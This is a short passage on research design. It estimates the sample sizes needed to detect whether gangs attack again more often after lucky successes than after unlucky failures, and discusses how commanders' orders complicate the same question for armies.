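Suppose 40% of gangs attack again within a month of a lucky success, compared with 20% after an unlucky failure. With about 80 cases of each kind, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. The Hollenbeck records, with 349 attacks between known gangs, might be enough if they included the outcomes. But if the true figures were 30% and 25%, researchers would need about 1,250 cases of each kind, which a single police division is unlikely to provide even over decades.

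Armies pose another difficulty because generals also learn from success and failure. If a general orders every unit to copy a successful raid, the units will seem to be just following orders, even though the raid's payoff caused the change. Dated orders, and the reports commanders read before issuing them, could show whether the raid's success influenced the decision. Fighters' accounts would also help, particularly if some units ignored an order after seeing what happened to those who obeyed.
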